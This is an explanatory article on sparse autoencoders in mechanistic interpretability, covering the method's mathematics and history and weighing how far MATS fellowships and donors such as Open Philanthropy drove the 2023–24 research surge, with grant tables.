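# Funded Fellowships and the Sparse Autoencoder Research Surge of 2023 to 2024

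## Sparse autoencoders, research fellowships and the question of cause

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. SAEs are a method in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out what its parts compute. The method drew a surge of papers, software tools and projects from late 2023 through 2024. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called it "a big focus" of the field's recent work in the 2024 talk *Sparse Autoencoders*. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., January 2025) described the family of methods that includes SAEs as the most popular way of decomposing a network without labelled examples.

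Many of the people doing this work were newcomers, and many of these newcomers came in through fellowships that philanthropic donors paid for. The most important was MATS, the ML Alignment and Theory Scholars program, which pairs newcomers to AI safety with research mentors for about ten weeks. Mentors had a large say in what their fellows worked on, so the fellowships may have produced the surge. They may instead have given people a route into a subject that others were already taking up from published work, chiefly that of the AI company Anthropic. The answer would help show how far a few donors and mentors can steer a small research field.

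### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

A neural network processes an input by passing lists of numbers, called activations, from layer to layer. Each neuron in a layer supplies one of these numbers. Interpretation would be easy if every neuron had one meaning. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic and Harvard, describes an ideal image classifier with one neuron for the colour red, another for left-facing curves and another for dog snouts. Some neurons in vision models come close to this, but such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), also from Anthropic, reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron like this polysemantic, and an observer learns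 very little from knowing that it fired.

The best-known explanation is superposition. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, and researchers usually take it to be a direction in the space of activations. A layer of 512 neurons can have only 512 directions at right angles to one another. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. The overlap can be small because a space with many dimensions contains a great many directions that are almost at right angles. But it still causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, others whose directions overlap with it look slightly active too.

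Elhage and colleagues showed that this can happen by training very small networks on artificial data, so that they knew the true features in advance. Each network had to compress five features into two dimensions and then restore them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When the features were equally important and each was active on only 5% of inputs, it kept all five and spread their directions into a regular pentagon. A purely linear network never does this, because it lacks the ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and so removes some of the interference. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

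A neuron can be polysemantic for reasons other than superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a neuron that either fires or stays silent, and that must help predict the next word in four equally likely situations. If it fires in only one situation, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires in two, the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the ambiguous neuron even where no directions overlap. This was one reason the Anthropic team stopped trying to build language models free of superposition. They turned instead to separating the features of an ordinary network after training.

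### How a sparse autoencoder works

Dictionary learning is the family of methods that rewrites data as sparse combinations of learned directions, the "dictionary". "Sparse" means that only a few directions take part in describing any one piece of data. A sparse autoencoder is a simple member of the family, with two steps. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list of numbers f:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

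Each entry of f is the strength of one latent, the name for a single unit of the autoencoder. W is a matrix with one row per latent, and b is a list of adjustable offsets. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector by adding up the latents' directions, each scaled by its strength:

x̂ = Df

The columns of D are those directions. Training adjusts W, b and D to make the following quantity small, on average, over a very large number of activation vectors:

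loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖f‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The right-hand term is a penalty equal to the sum of all the latents' strengths multiplied by a constant α. A larger α leaves fewer latents active and makes the reconstruction worse. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) used the transpose of the encoder matrix as the decoder and held every latent's direction at length one. Without that constraint, the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to match.

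Researchers describe a sparse autoencoder by its dictionary size and its L0. The dictionary size is the number of latents, which researchers usually set as a multiple of the number of dimensions in x. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. L0 is the average number of latents active on an input.

Neither number shows whether a latent means anything, so Bricken and colleagues looked at what activated it. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the places where the latent was active, and 98% of the places where it was strongly active. The neuron that tracked it most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages. They also looked for one overall score to guide the work, found nothing satisfactory, and instead used several measures and read examples by hand. The method therefore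 left many problems unsolved, and people with modest computing power could work on some of them. Cunningham and colleagues did most of their work on language models of 70 million and 410 million parameters, which are tiny compared with commercial systems. That probably helped the method spread among newcomers, whoever introduced them to it.

A sparse autoencoder's latent may not match a real feature of the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial data whose true features they knew, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. The number of papers from 2024 therefore reflects researchers' interest in the method but is a poor measure of its merit.

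### A worked example

A case small enough to do by hand has three features in two dimensions. Their directions all have length one and lie 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

Elhage and colleagues note that this triangle is the best arrangement for three features of equal importance and rarity. In this example, the three directions are the rows of W and the columns of D, and b is zero. The encoder finds each latent's strength by taking the dot product of x and that latent's direction, then replacing negative results with zero. The dot product of any two different directions is −½.

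If only feature 1 is active, with strength 2, then x = (2, 0) and the three products are 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU turns them into 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns 2 × d₁ = (2, 0). The recovery is exact because all the interference was negative and the ReLU removed it.

If features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1, their directions add up to x = (½, √3/2), and the products are ½, ½ and −1. After the ReLU, the strengths are ½, ½ and 0. The autoencoder picks the right two latents but gives each half its true strength, because each feature subtracts ½ from the other. Doubling the encoder's weights would correct this case, but the lone feature of strength 2 would then come out as 4. If all three features are active with strength 1, their directions cancel, so x is (0, 0) and all three strengths come out as 0.

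How much this matters depends on how often features are active together. If each of the three is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then only about one in a hundred of the inputs with any active feature has two or more, and the encoder is nearly always right. If each is active half the time, the share rises to four in seven, and the same encoder is wrong more often than not.

The example also shows the purpose of the penalty. The three directions cancel when added in equal amounts, so the strengths (2, 0, 0) and (3, 1, 1) describe the same activation vector and give the same reconstruction error. Their totals are 2 and 5, so the penalty is lower for the description with one active feature.

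### How a research fellowship works

MATS groups its fellows (called "scholars" in its documents from the period) into streams, each under one mentor or mentoring team. The programme chooses the mentors, who then choose fellows to suit their own projects. In the programme's retrospective on its winter 2023–24 round, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues describe mentors as usually "shaping" a fellow's research, though some assigned a topic or offered a list.

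In that round, Nanda's applicants began in November 2023 with a month of remote training, which covered SAEs and included both *Toy Models of Superposition* and *Towards Monosemanticity* on its reading list. The research phase ran in Berkeley from 8 January to 15 March 2024. Fellows met their mentors at least once a week, submitted a research plan halfway through and presented their results at a symposium. A separate organisation, AI Safety Support, offered them a stipend of $4,800 a month, and MATS covered office space, housing and computing costs.

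After the ten-week main programme, selected fellows could go on to an extension phase, which in 2024 ran from April into July, with most of them in London or working remotely. According to the *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, almost all of these fellows felt that they had only begun to build momentum in the main programme and were far from publishable results. To get in, they needed their mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and, as a rule, outside funding. This usually came from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a donor-supported fund that makes small grants, many of them to individual AI safety researchers, or from Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder since renamed Coefficient Giving. *Applying to MATS* (2026) describes a longer extension of six to twelve months, which about three-quarters of fellows enter.

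Donors were involved at several points. Open Philanthropy was the largest funder of MATS in this period, the stipends also needed funding, and an outside grant counted in a fellow's favour when MATS decided on extensions. Rocket and colleagues add that the number of places in a round depended partly on how enthusiastic funders were about its mentors. A donor could therefore affect the mix of research without choosing a topic. Constellation, an AI safety office in Berkeley, offered another route into the field that same winter through its Astra Fellowship.

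### Four explanations of the surge

The strongest claim is that the fellowships created the surge and that there would have been little of it without them. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who was a MATS mentor in winter 2023–24 and blogs as agarriga, comes near to this view in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*. He attributes "a lot" of the method's popularity to Nanda's charisma and the "sheer amount of excitable young people he was mentoring". Garriga-Alonso was well placed to see this, but he also writes that he did not follow the excitement at its height, and he places Cunningham and colleagues at the company Conjecture, which is not among the affiliations on their paper. His remark is good evidence of how the surge looked to a colleague, but weaker evidence of what would have happened without the mentoring, and he does not attribute all of the popularity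 to Nanda and the people he mentored.

The opposite view, transmission, is that the idea was already spreading through published work and the fellowships were one of the channels that carried it. Bricken and colleagues lend this some support. They credit earlier interim reports by researchers who had independently taken up sparse autoencoders in response to *Toy Models of Superposition*, work that led to the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. On this view, a keen newcomer in early 2024 would have found the subject anyway, and MATS mainly affected where that person worked and who answered their questions.

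Enlargement lies between transmission and creation. On this account, the idea would have spread anyway, but stipends, mentors and months of protected time turned passing interest into finished papers and working tools, so the surge became bigger or came sooner. This is the easiest explanation to believe but the hardest to make precise, because it depends on how much the fellowships added. Adding a tenth to the output would hardly differ from transmission, while multiplying it by five would be close to creation.

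The last explanation is that a small circle of people and funders produced both the fellowships and the interest in SAEs. Lee Sharkey's roles make this plausible. He co-wrote one of the early reports on SAEs and the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, mentored for MATS in winter 2023–24, and was first author of the review that called the family of methods the most popular. Seven of that review's 29 authors had been MATS mentors that winter. In the LessWrong comments on the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, readers had a related argument about why so many fellows wanted jobs at the leading AI companies. One held that MATS influences what its fellows care about, since it selects both them and their mentors. Another replied that the applicant pool was already skewed, in part because funding had favoured the kind of research those companies can do. Neither was discussing SAEs in particular,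 but the same disagreement applies to them. Such circles are normal in a young specialty, so the overlap of names cannot by itself show that this one caused anything.

All four claims depend on what would have happened without the fellowship, the grant or the mentor's choice. The effect on a person can differ from the effect on the field. A fellow may owe a whole career to MATS even though somebody else would have written much the same paper a few months later. A fellow who would have become a researcher anyway may have worked on SAEs only because of the mentor. Evidence about individual lives is much better for judging how a fellow was affected than for judging what the field would have done.

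The explanations do lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | Timing | Authorship | Work elsewhere | After leading mentors lose interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | Little work before the fellowship rounds, then a rise some months after each one | Fellows and their mentors write most of the early papers | Scarce, or late and built on fellows' work | A steep fall, since the supply of new projects stops |
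| Transmission | A rise after each major publication, whether or not a round is running | Fellows appear roughly in proportion to their numbers in the field | Similar growth at the same time among people with no fellowship ties | Fellows move on and others continue |
| Enlargement | A start that follows publications and a steeper climb as rounds finish | Fellows are over-represented, above all in tools and follow-up work | Real growth, but slower or on a smaller scale | A partial fall, mostly among fellows |
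| Common source | Publications, choices of mentor and grants shift together | The same few names recur among authors, mentors and grant advisers | Growth mainly in groups with ties to the circle | Mentors, laboratories and funders turn away at about the same time |

Timing is the weakest of these tests. Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* on 4 October 2023, and *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24* gives 20 October as the opening date for applications. A rise in papers the following spring could be a response to either event. Papers also appear well after the work begins, since a fellow who settled on a project in January might finish the paper during an extension that ended in July. A better test would use the dates when people chose their topics, but publication records seldom include them.

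Authorship is easier to count, but affiliations are hard to interpret. Hoagy Cunningham's affiliations on the 2023 paper are MATS and EleutherAI, an open research group. His work could count as a product of the fellowship or as part of the independent activity expected under transmission, and his affiliations do not show who chose the topic. A mentor's name on a fellow's paper is also ambiguous, because the mentor might have done the same project alone or with a doctoral student.

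Work done outside the fellowships is the best evidence in the table for distinguishing creation from transmission. If people who had no contact with MATS took up SAEs at the same time and at a similar rate, that would be strong evidence against creation. But such people are hard to find. An academic group that began in late 2024 might have learned the method from Anthropic's papers but relied on software that fellows wrote, which would fit enlargement better than transmission.

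The period after the surge is the closest thing to an experiment, because the mentors' enthusiasm faded while the published papers remained available. But it is poorly controlled, since mentors may have abandoned the method because of disappointing results that everyone else could also read. Garriga-Alonso's account of the decline includes both an accumulation of discouraging findings and an announcement by Google DeepMind's interpretability team that it was stopping work on SAEs, which he calls the apparent turning point. A general fall in interest would fit any of the four explanations. The order of events is more informative, particularly whether researchers with no ties to the mentors dropped the method before them, after them or not at all.

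## The order of discovery, 2021 to 2024

Long before the surge, researchers applied dictionary learning to word embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent words in older language software. Bricken and colleagues name several groups that found interpretable structure in these embeddings, one of which used a sparse autoencoder.

Work on transformers, the networks behind modern language models, followed in March 2021. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, studied BERT, a 12-layer language model from Google. The team came from Facebook AI Research, UC Berkeley and New York University. One member, Bruno Olshausen, had co-written founding papers on sparse coding in the 1990s. They assumed that every activation vector x in the network has the form

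x = Φα + ε

The columns of Φ are the learned directions, α is a list of non-negative strengths, most of them zero, and ε is leftover noise. The decoder of a sparse autoencoder adds up directions in the same way, but the autoencoder computes the strengths in one pass, while Yun and colleagues used an algorithm that searches iteratively for the best strengths for each vector. The Anthropic team later preferred the autoencoder because it copes with very large datasets. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the network itself cannot access.

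One direction in BERT responded to the word "left" in the sense of leaving. At the bottom of the network it also responded to other senses of the word, but by layer 4 it no longer did. A simple classifier using only the strength of this direction could tell the verb from other uses with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.5%. A copy of BERT specially trained to label parts of speech scored 96.3%. The result covers only one word, but it is as clear as many that caused excitement in 2023.

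No surge followed the work of Yun and colleagues. Two and a half years later, a member of Cunningham's team wrote that a literature search had found little else. The comment appeared under *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, the post announcing the team's paper. One likely reason is that Yun and colleagues offered dictionary learning as a way to visualise a network, without a theory of why single neurons are so hard to interpret. There were also few people in AI safety working on language models in this way in 2021.

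### From toy models to the interim report

*Toy Models of Superposition* supplied the theory in September 2022. If the theory is right, a method that finds at most one direction per neuron must miss some of a network's features. Elhage and colleagues described three approaches, all of which Anthropic then explored: building networks without superposition, using dictionary learning on ordinary networks, and combining the two.

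Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge took up the dictionary learning option at Conjecture, an AI safety company. They published early results in December 2022, in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They first generated artificial activation vectors from known features, with twice as many features as dimensions. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the vectors and checked whether its directions matched the true ones, using a score called mean max cosine similarity:

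MMCS = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(gᵢ, dⱼ)

The score is the average, over the n true features gᵢ, of the cosine similarity between gᵢ and the learned direction dⱼ closest to it. If a dictionary contains two of three features exactly and its nearest match to the third is 60 degrees off, the score is (1 + 1 + ½)/3, or about 0.83. The autoencoder recovered nearly all the features over an almost tenfold range of penalties. It also did so when the dictionary had up to eight times as many latents as there were true features. Sharkey and his co-authors had not expected such a simple method to work, and neither had a couple of other researchers they had spoken to.

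The true features of a real network are unknown, so they looked for indirect signs of success, such as agreement between dictionaries of different sizes. They reasoned that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one, so two that agree have probably both found true features. The dictionaries often disagreed when tested on a small six-layer transformer of their own with 256-dimensional internal vectors. (Bricken and colleagues later described this model as having one layer.) The report also gave a very tentative estimate of more than 100,000 features. Sharkey later regretted publishing that number, because many readers took it too seriously, and called the language model results "underwhelming".

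At this point the method worked on artificial data but not yet on a language model. The researchers published anyway, without code, so that others could build on the work. They had done it as part of their jobs at Conjecture, with no fellowship involved. They thanked Trenton Bricken for comments, and ten months later he was the first author of Anthropic's paper.

### The update and the replications

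Sharkey, Braun and Millidge did a little more work in January and February 2023 and posted it as slides, *Minor sparse coding update*, at the end of April. They raised the number of true features in the artificial data to eight times the number of dimensions, and shrank the language model's internal vectors from 256 dimensions to 16. After these changes, the results on real and artificial data looked more alike. The slides list a random sample of 31 latents with guesses at their meanings, including Greek letters, the full stop after "Mr" or "Dr", and patients in medical text. They label six of these latents "polysemantic", four with a question mark.

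The slides also contain the earliest link between MATS and this line of work. Under next steps, Sharkey and colleagues noted that Pierre Peigné had already implemented a faster way of starting the training at SERI MATS, the programme's earlier name. Sharkey had mentored in the winter 2022–23 round. MATS therefore encountered the method within months of its first publication, well before Anthropic's paper, but through a mentor who had helped introduce it while working for a company.

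Cunningham and Logan Riggs, who also publishes as Logan Smith, reproduced the artificial-data result on 2 June 2023 and released their code. Two weeks later, in *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*, they used a small transformer with 32 dimensions and reported the same core results as the slides. They again found many more directions than dimensions, and the directions often matched those in larger dictionaries. Robert Huben published an explanation of the method and further tests that month, and in July Riggs reported hundreds of apparently interpretable latents in a small language model.

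Between the end of April and the end of September, nine posts with "sparse autoencoders" or "sparse coding" in their titles linked to Conjecture's report. At least seven came from Sharkey, Cunningham, Riggs or Huben. A lively research project was already under way before either of the well-known 2023 papers appeared, but it involved very few people.

### Cunningham's project and MATS

The dates make it hard to credit MATS with starting Cunningham's project. According to the *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, remote training for that round began on 5 June, three days after the first replication appeared, and the main research phase ran from 10 July to 1 September. In their announcement, the team described the project as four months of effort by three main researchers, which puts its start around mid-May.

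Cunningham's first post with a MATS label, *Autointerpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives*, came out on 17 July, a week into the research phase. It reports a test that was central to the later paper. GPT-4 reads five passages that strongly activate a latent and describes what they have in common. GPT-3.5 then uses the description to predict how strongly the latent will activate on each word of other passages. The latent's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. In one layer of neurons, the learned directions scored better on average than single neurons or random directions.

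Sharkey was one of the 15 mentors that summer, and he later described the paper as "a project which I supervised". Cunningham was very likely a fellow in his stream. MATS lists Cunningham as the only fellow on the paper. The other two main researchers, Riggs and Aidan Ewart, gave no MATS affiliation, and neither did Huben. Sharkey was by then affiliated with Apollo Research, another AI safety organisation.

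In their acknowledgements, Cunningham and colleagues write that MATS, with funding from AI Safety Support, "greatly helped" Cunningham. The LTFF supported Riggs, and Open Philanthropy supported Huben. OpenAI gave credits for using its models, and the cloud company CoreWeave provided computing through EleutherAI.

Some version of this paper would probably have appeared without MATS. The project was already under way, Riggs and Huben had other funding, and EleutherAI supplied the computers. But Cunningham was responsible for the automatic scoring and the work on neuron layers, so the paper might have been later or weaker without his full-time summer. The fellowship may also have affected the choice of topic before the programme began, since Cunningham knew by early June that he would take part, and a fellow who expects to work with a particular mentor has good reason to start on that mentor's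 subject. MATS therefore seems to have mattered less to this project than Sharkey did, although the programme gave him one way to supervise it.

### Two papers in nineteen days

Cunningham and colleagues submitted their paper on 15 September 2023. Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* on 4 October, the same day Cunningham's team posted a third version of their paper. Three days later, Huben (2023) described the similarities and differences between the two teams' work in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*. He wrote that both teams had followed the lead of the interim report, though he did not know how directly it had inspired Anthropic. He believed both were "pleasantly surprised" to find the other working along similar lines.

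Cunningham's team looked for features mainly in the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a transformer reads and then adds to. Anthropic looked in an MLP layer, one of the blocks of neurons that do part of the network's processing.

| | Cunningham's team | Anthropic's team |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, public models with 6 and 24 layers | One-layer model built for the study, with about 13 million parameters by Huben's estimate |
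| Part studied | Mainly the residual stream | MLP layer |
| Vectors used to train an autoencoder | 5 to 50 million | 8 billion |
| Encoder and decoder | Shared weights | Separate weights |
| Latents that stop responding | Left alone | Reset during training |
| Affiliations | EleutherAI, MATS, Bristol AI Safety Centre, Apollo Research | Anthropic |
| Fellowships and grants acknowledged | MATS, LTFF, Open Philanthropy | None |

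Cunningham's team used the same weights for the encoder and decoder because they expected the direction that detects a feature to be much the same as the direction that represents it. Sharing weights also halves the memory needed. Anthropic found that separate weights let the encoder tilt its directions away from those of similar latents, which reduces confusion between them. Neel Nanda, who replicated Anthropic's work, found only moderate agreement between the two sets of directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.5. In the discussion under Huben's post, members of Cunningham's team gave different views on whether to share weights and expected future research to settle the question, which made it a good project for a newcomer.

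Cunningham's team compared their latents with directions from several older methods, scoring 150 from each for interpretability. In the early layers of Pythia-70M, the latents were easier to interpret than the older methods' directions. By layer 4 they were about level with the best older method, and in the last layer they had almost no advantage. To test whether the latents affected the model's behaviour, the team used a sentence where Alice gives a snack to Bob and changed the strengths of selected latents to move the model's prediction from Bob to Vanessa. This took fewer changes than the same edit with principal components, a standard way of breaking data into directions.

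They acknowledged that the autoencoders missed some information. When they replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40, so the reconstruction had lost a good deal. The method also struggled on MLP layers. In one dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half the latents were active enough to score.

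Anthropic had the resources to deal with some of these problems. Its team trained on at least 160 times as many vectors and found that more data made the latents sharper. The team also published browsable displays for 90 dictionaries and an appendix of training advice. But its language model was far simpler. Huben counted about 200,000 parameters outside the tables that convert between words and vectors, compared with 19 million and 300 million in the two Pythia models.

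### Was it a multiple discovery?

In reply to Huben's comparison, one reader said that the field was in a period of multiple discovery, in which several people make the same discovery at about the same time, and concluded that no single team was critical. If that is right, a fellowship that supported one of the teams made little difference to whether the discovery happened.

But the two teams were not fully independent. Bricken had commented on the interim report before its publication. Cunningham and colleagues thanked Adam Jermyn, one of the main contributors to Anthropic's paper, for feedback on an earlier version of theirs, and Anthropic in turn thanked Cunningham, Riggs, Huben and Ewart. Bricken and colleagues also wrote that Sharkey and his co-authors "deserve credit" for concentrating on sparse autoencoders when Anthropic was trying them as one of several approaches. The teams' work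 is more accurately described as two branches of one line of research that goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition*.

Even so, the reader's conclusion holds for the 2023 papers. Each team would very probably have published even if the other had not existed, because Anthropic had its own programme of experiments and Cunningham's team finished first.

The interim report's influence is harder to judge because both teams knew about the report. In a later review posted under Conjecture's report, Sharkey estimated that it had brought this research forward by 0.1 to 4 months. The range is wide, so the estimate is rough, but an author has little reason to play down his own influence, and even four months is short. Anthropic's list of contributions makes the estimate believable. Many of the authors had tried both traditional dictionary learning and sparse autoencoders on toy problems, and Bricken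 had argued for autoencoders within the team. If Sharkey is about right, the method would have been available by early 2024 without him or any fellowship.

His estimate covers only how soon the research would have happened, not how many people would have taken part. Sharkey drew newcomers in by answering their questions and supervising their work, and if the method had arrived a few months later, a different set of people could have worked on it.

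### The dispute over which paper mattered

The LTFF had supported both Cunningham and Riggs, and it later had to explain to donors what the two researchers' work had achieved. Its payout report, *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), highlighted the grant to Riggs. Linch Zhang, who wrote that part, said he was not an expert, but his impression was that the sparse autoencoder work by the independent researchers and Anthropic included "some of the most meaningful advances" in AI safety and interpretability in 2023.

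An unnamed senior figure in technical AI safety read a private draft and strongly disagreed. This person considered Anthropic's work much more valuable because, although both papers had come out at around the same time, only Anthropic's contained enough evidence to make the method worth extending. Zhang added the objection to the published report and called it plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing.

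Either account could be biased. Zhang was describing a project that his own fund had paid for. The critic's name and affiliation are unknown, so readers cannot tell whether the critic had a stake in it.

The critic's view of the evidence has considerable merit. A method that loses so much information and barely beats older techniques in the last layer could easily have been a dead end. Anthropic's team examined individual latents much more closely and showed that some were far more specific than any single neuron. But the critic goes too far in treating Anthropic's paper as sufficient by itself. Its results came from a one-layer model, so it was unclear whether they would carry over to larger ones. Bricken and colleagues argued that they might, citing the independent team's results on larger models and preliminary results of their own. The independent paper also passed academic review, and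 Cunningham and colleagues presented it in 2024 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

A paper can be valuable without setting off a surge. Yun and colleagues published 21 months before the interim report and drew in few people. The interim report had a clearer effect, since Cunningham's team started from it, but the group around it was still tiny in September 2023. This timing suggests that being first was not enough to start the surge.

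Here the evidence favours Anthropic. Its team had invited several outside researchers to comment before publication, including Nanda, who soon became the most prominent MATS mentor for this subject. He trained his own autoencoder on a different one-layer model and replicated the main results. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, he called the paper "awesome" and said he was excited about what sparse autoencoders could do for the field. He also released two trained autoencoders, rough training code and a tutorial. The paper was on his MATS reading list by November, so Anthropic's publication led quickly and directly to projects by the fellows in his stream.

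Nanda's replication also left newcomers problems to work on. He found that more than half of his latents hardly ever activated, and that nearly all of these pointed in the same direction in the encoder. He could not work out what the direction meant, and when he tried to train it away, the same problem appeared in a new direction. Anthropic's paper listed further open questions, such as how to recognise a good latent, how the compute required grows with the size of the model, and whether another penalty would work better than the usual one.

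A reader of Sharkey's review gave a simple example of the trouble with the usual penalty. Suppose an autoencoder with one latent must reproduce the number 2, and its loss is the squared error plus the size of its answer x:

(x − 2)² + x

The slope of this expression is 2(x − 2) + 1, which is zero at x = 1.5, so the autoencoder does best when its output is too low. A student can understand the problem in a minute and test a remedy on a small model. Cunningham's team reported that one training run took less than an hour on a single graphics processor.

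The independent researchers had also tried to recruit. They released their code, and their announcement invited other researchers to join them on EleutherAI's public Discord server. Their work may have influenced the people who were already paying attention, some of whom went on to teach others. But the two papers came out only 19 days apart, so counting later publications by date cannot separate their effects.

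### Scaling up

Anthropic published its next major paper on the method, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, in May 2024. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on any one token (a word or piece of a word). The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. Anthropic also briefly offered the public "Golden Gate Claude", a version of the model with the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge turned up so far that the model mentioned the bridge in nearly every conversation.

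*Scaling Monosemanticity* resolved the main doubt about the 2023 papers, which was whether the method would work on a large model. It came too late to have started the surge, since the winter MATS fellows were already in their extension phase. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were also working on large sparse autoencoders and published theirs in the following months. The paper could still have persuaded people to stay with the method, or to take it up in the second half of the year.

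By then the two branches had partly merged. Cunningham had joined Anthropic and co-written the paper. Zhang and colleagues believed that the company had hired more than one of the independent researchers whose sparse autoencoder work the LTFF had funded. Anthropic's later output therefore does not reliably show what would have happened without grants and fellowships, because some of the people producing it had earlier been supported by them.

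## Grant records and who paid

Philanthropic money reached sparse autoencoder research through earmarked grants and general support. An earmarked grant's stated purpose mentions sparse autoencoders or sparse coding, so the funder knew what it was paying for. General support goes to a programme such as MATS, where mentors and fellows choose the subject. The sums for general support are far larger, but they are much weaker evidence of what the funder wanted.

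### Open Philanthropy's grants to MATS

Open Philanthropy first supported MATS in November 2021. Most of the figures below come from its own grant pages, including *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*, *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) and *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024). The date of the larger winter award comes from Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)* (2023). Good Ventures is a foundation that makes grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. Three figures come from Longterm Wiki, which copies grant records, in entries such as *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* and *MATS Research — General Support*.

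| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | BERI | $1,008,127 | Second MATS round | Open Philanthropy |
| June 2023 | AI Safety Support | $1,240,840 | Summer 2023 round | Longterm Wiki |
| June 2023 | BERI | $428,942 | Summer 2023 round | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Support | $732,631 | Winter 2023–24 round | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2023 | BERI | $2,641,368 | MATS, no round named | Open Philanthropy |
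| May 2024 | AI Safety Support | $2,381,609 | Summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 rounds | Open Philanthropy |
| June 2024 | MATS Research | $3,382,029 | Summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 rounds | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2024 | AI Safety Support | $709,567 | Extension for up to ten mentors and fellows | Longterm Wiki |
| 2025 | MATS Research | $2,321,550 | Research projects of the winter 2024–25 round | Open Philanthropy |
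| May 2025 | MATS Research | $23,648,000 | General support over two years | Longterm Wiki |

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) was MATS's fiscal sponsor, the charity that handled its money, until 2024. AI Safety Support paid the fellows' stipends. MATS therefore drew on at least two accounts for each round, and readers can easily mistake one grant for the whole cost. The $732,631 for winter 2023–24 was about a fifth of the $3,373,999 that Open Philanthropy awarded that November. Some of the BERI money may have gone to later expenses, so the winter round's share was between those two figures.

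MATS's own accounts support the later amounts. *Financial Transparency*, its list of donations received, shows payments from Open Philanthropy (under its new name, Coefficient Giving) of $3,000,000 in June 2024 and $382,029 that November, which add up exactly to the June 2024 award. The $23.6 million figure is less certain, because Longterm Wiki marks its own entry as having failed a source check. But MATS received $11,823,980 from Coefficient Giving on 23 July 2025, which is $20 less than half of the reported total. That looks like the first of two yearly payments, so the reported figure is very probably right.

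The descriptions of these grants do not include the term "sparse autoencoders". For the summer 2023 round, Open Philanthropy described MATS as offering mentorship in AI alignment. From November 2023 it wrote "AI alignment, interpretability, and governance", the closest it came to naming the method. By 2024 it had also moved the grants from its programme on AI risk to one on capacity building. It seems to have been paying to train researchers and leaving the choice of research topics to MATS.

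The largest grant came in 2025, too late to have caused the surge of 2023 and 2024. Enthusiasm for SAEs was already fading by then, so a funder that valued MATS mainly for its SAE research would probably not have chosen that moment for its largest award. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures together provided about 96% of the cash donations that MATS received in 2025. Funders with that share could have influenced the programme's research a great deal, but the grant descriptions show no sign that they used this influence to promote SAEs.

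### Tristan Hume and the other donors

In *MATS Funding*, an appeal on Manifund, where donors publicly back projects, MATS explained that a recent Open Philanthropy grant would cover a year of running costs but not another round of fellows. Ryan Kidd of MATS later reported that Manifund donors had paid for 8.5 more fellows in winter 2023–24, at $22,400 each. That comes to about $190,000.

One of the donors was Tristan Hume of Anthropic, who co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition* and *Towards Monosemanticity*. In its retrospective on the winter round, MATS listed him among the donors without whom it could not have run the programme. That is true of the donors as a group, which included Open Philanthropy, but Kidd's figures suggest that the round would still have taken place without the Manifund donations, on a smaller scale. If Hume gave only through Manifund, he contributed at most about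 $190,000 to the winter round.

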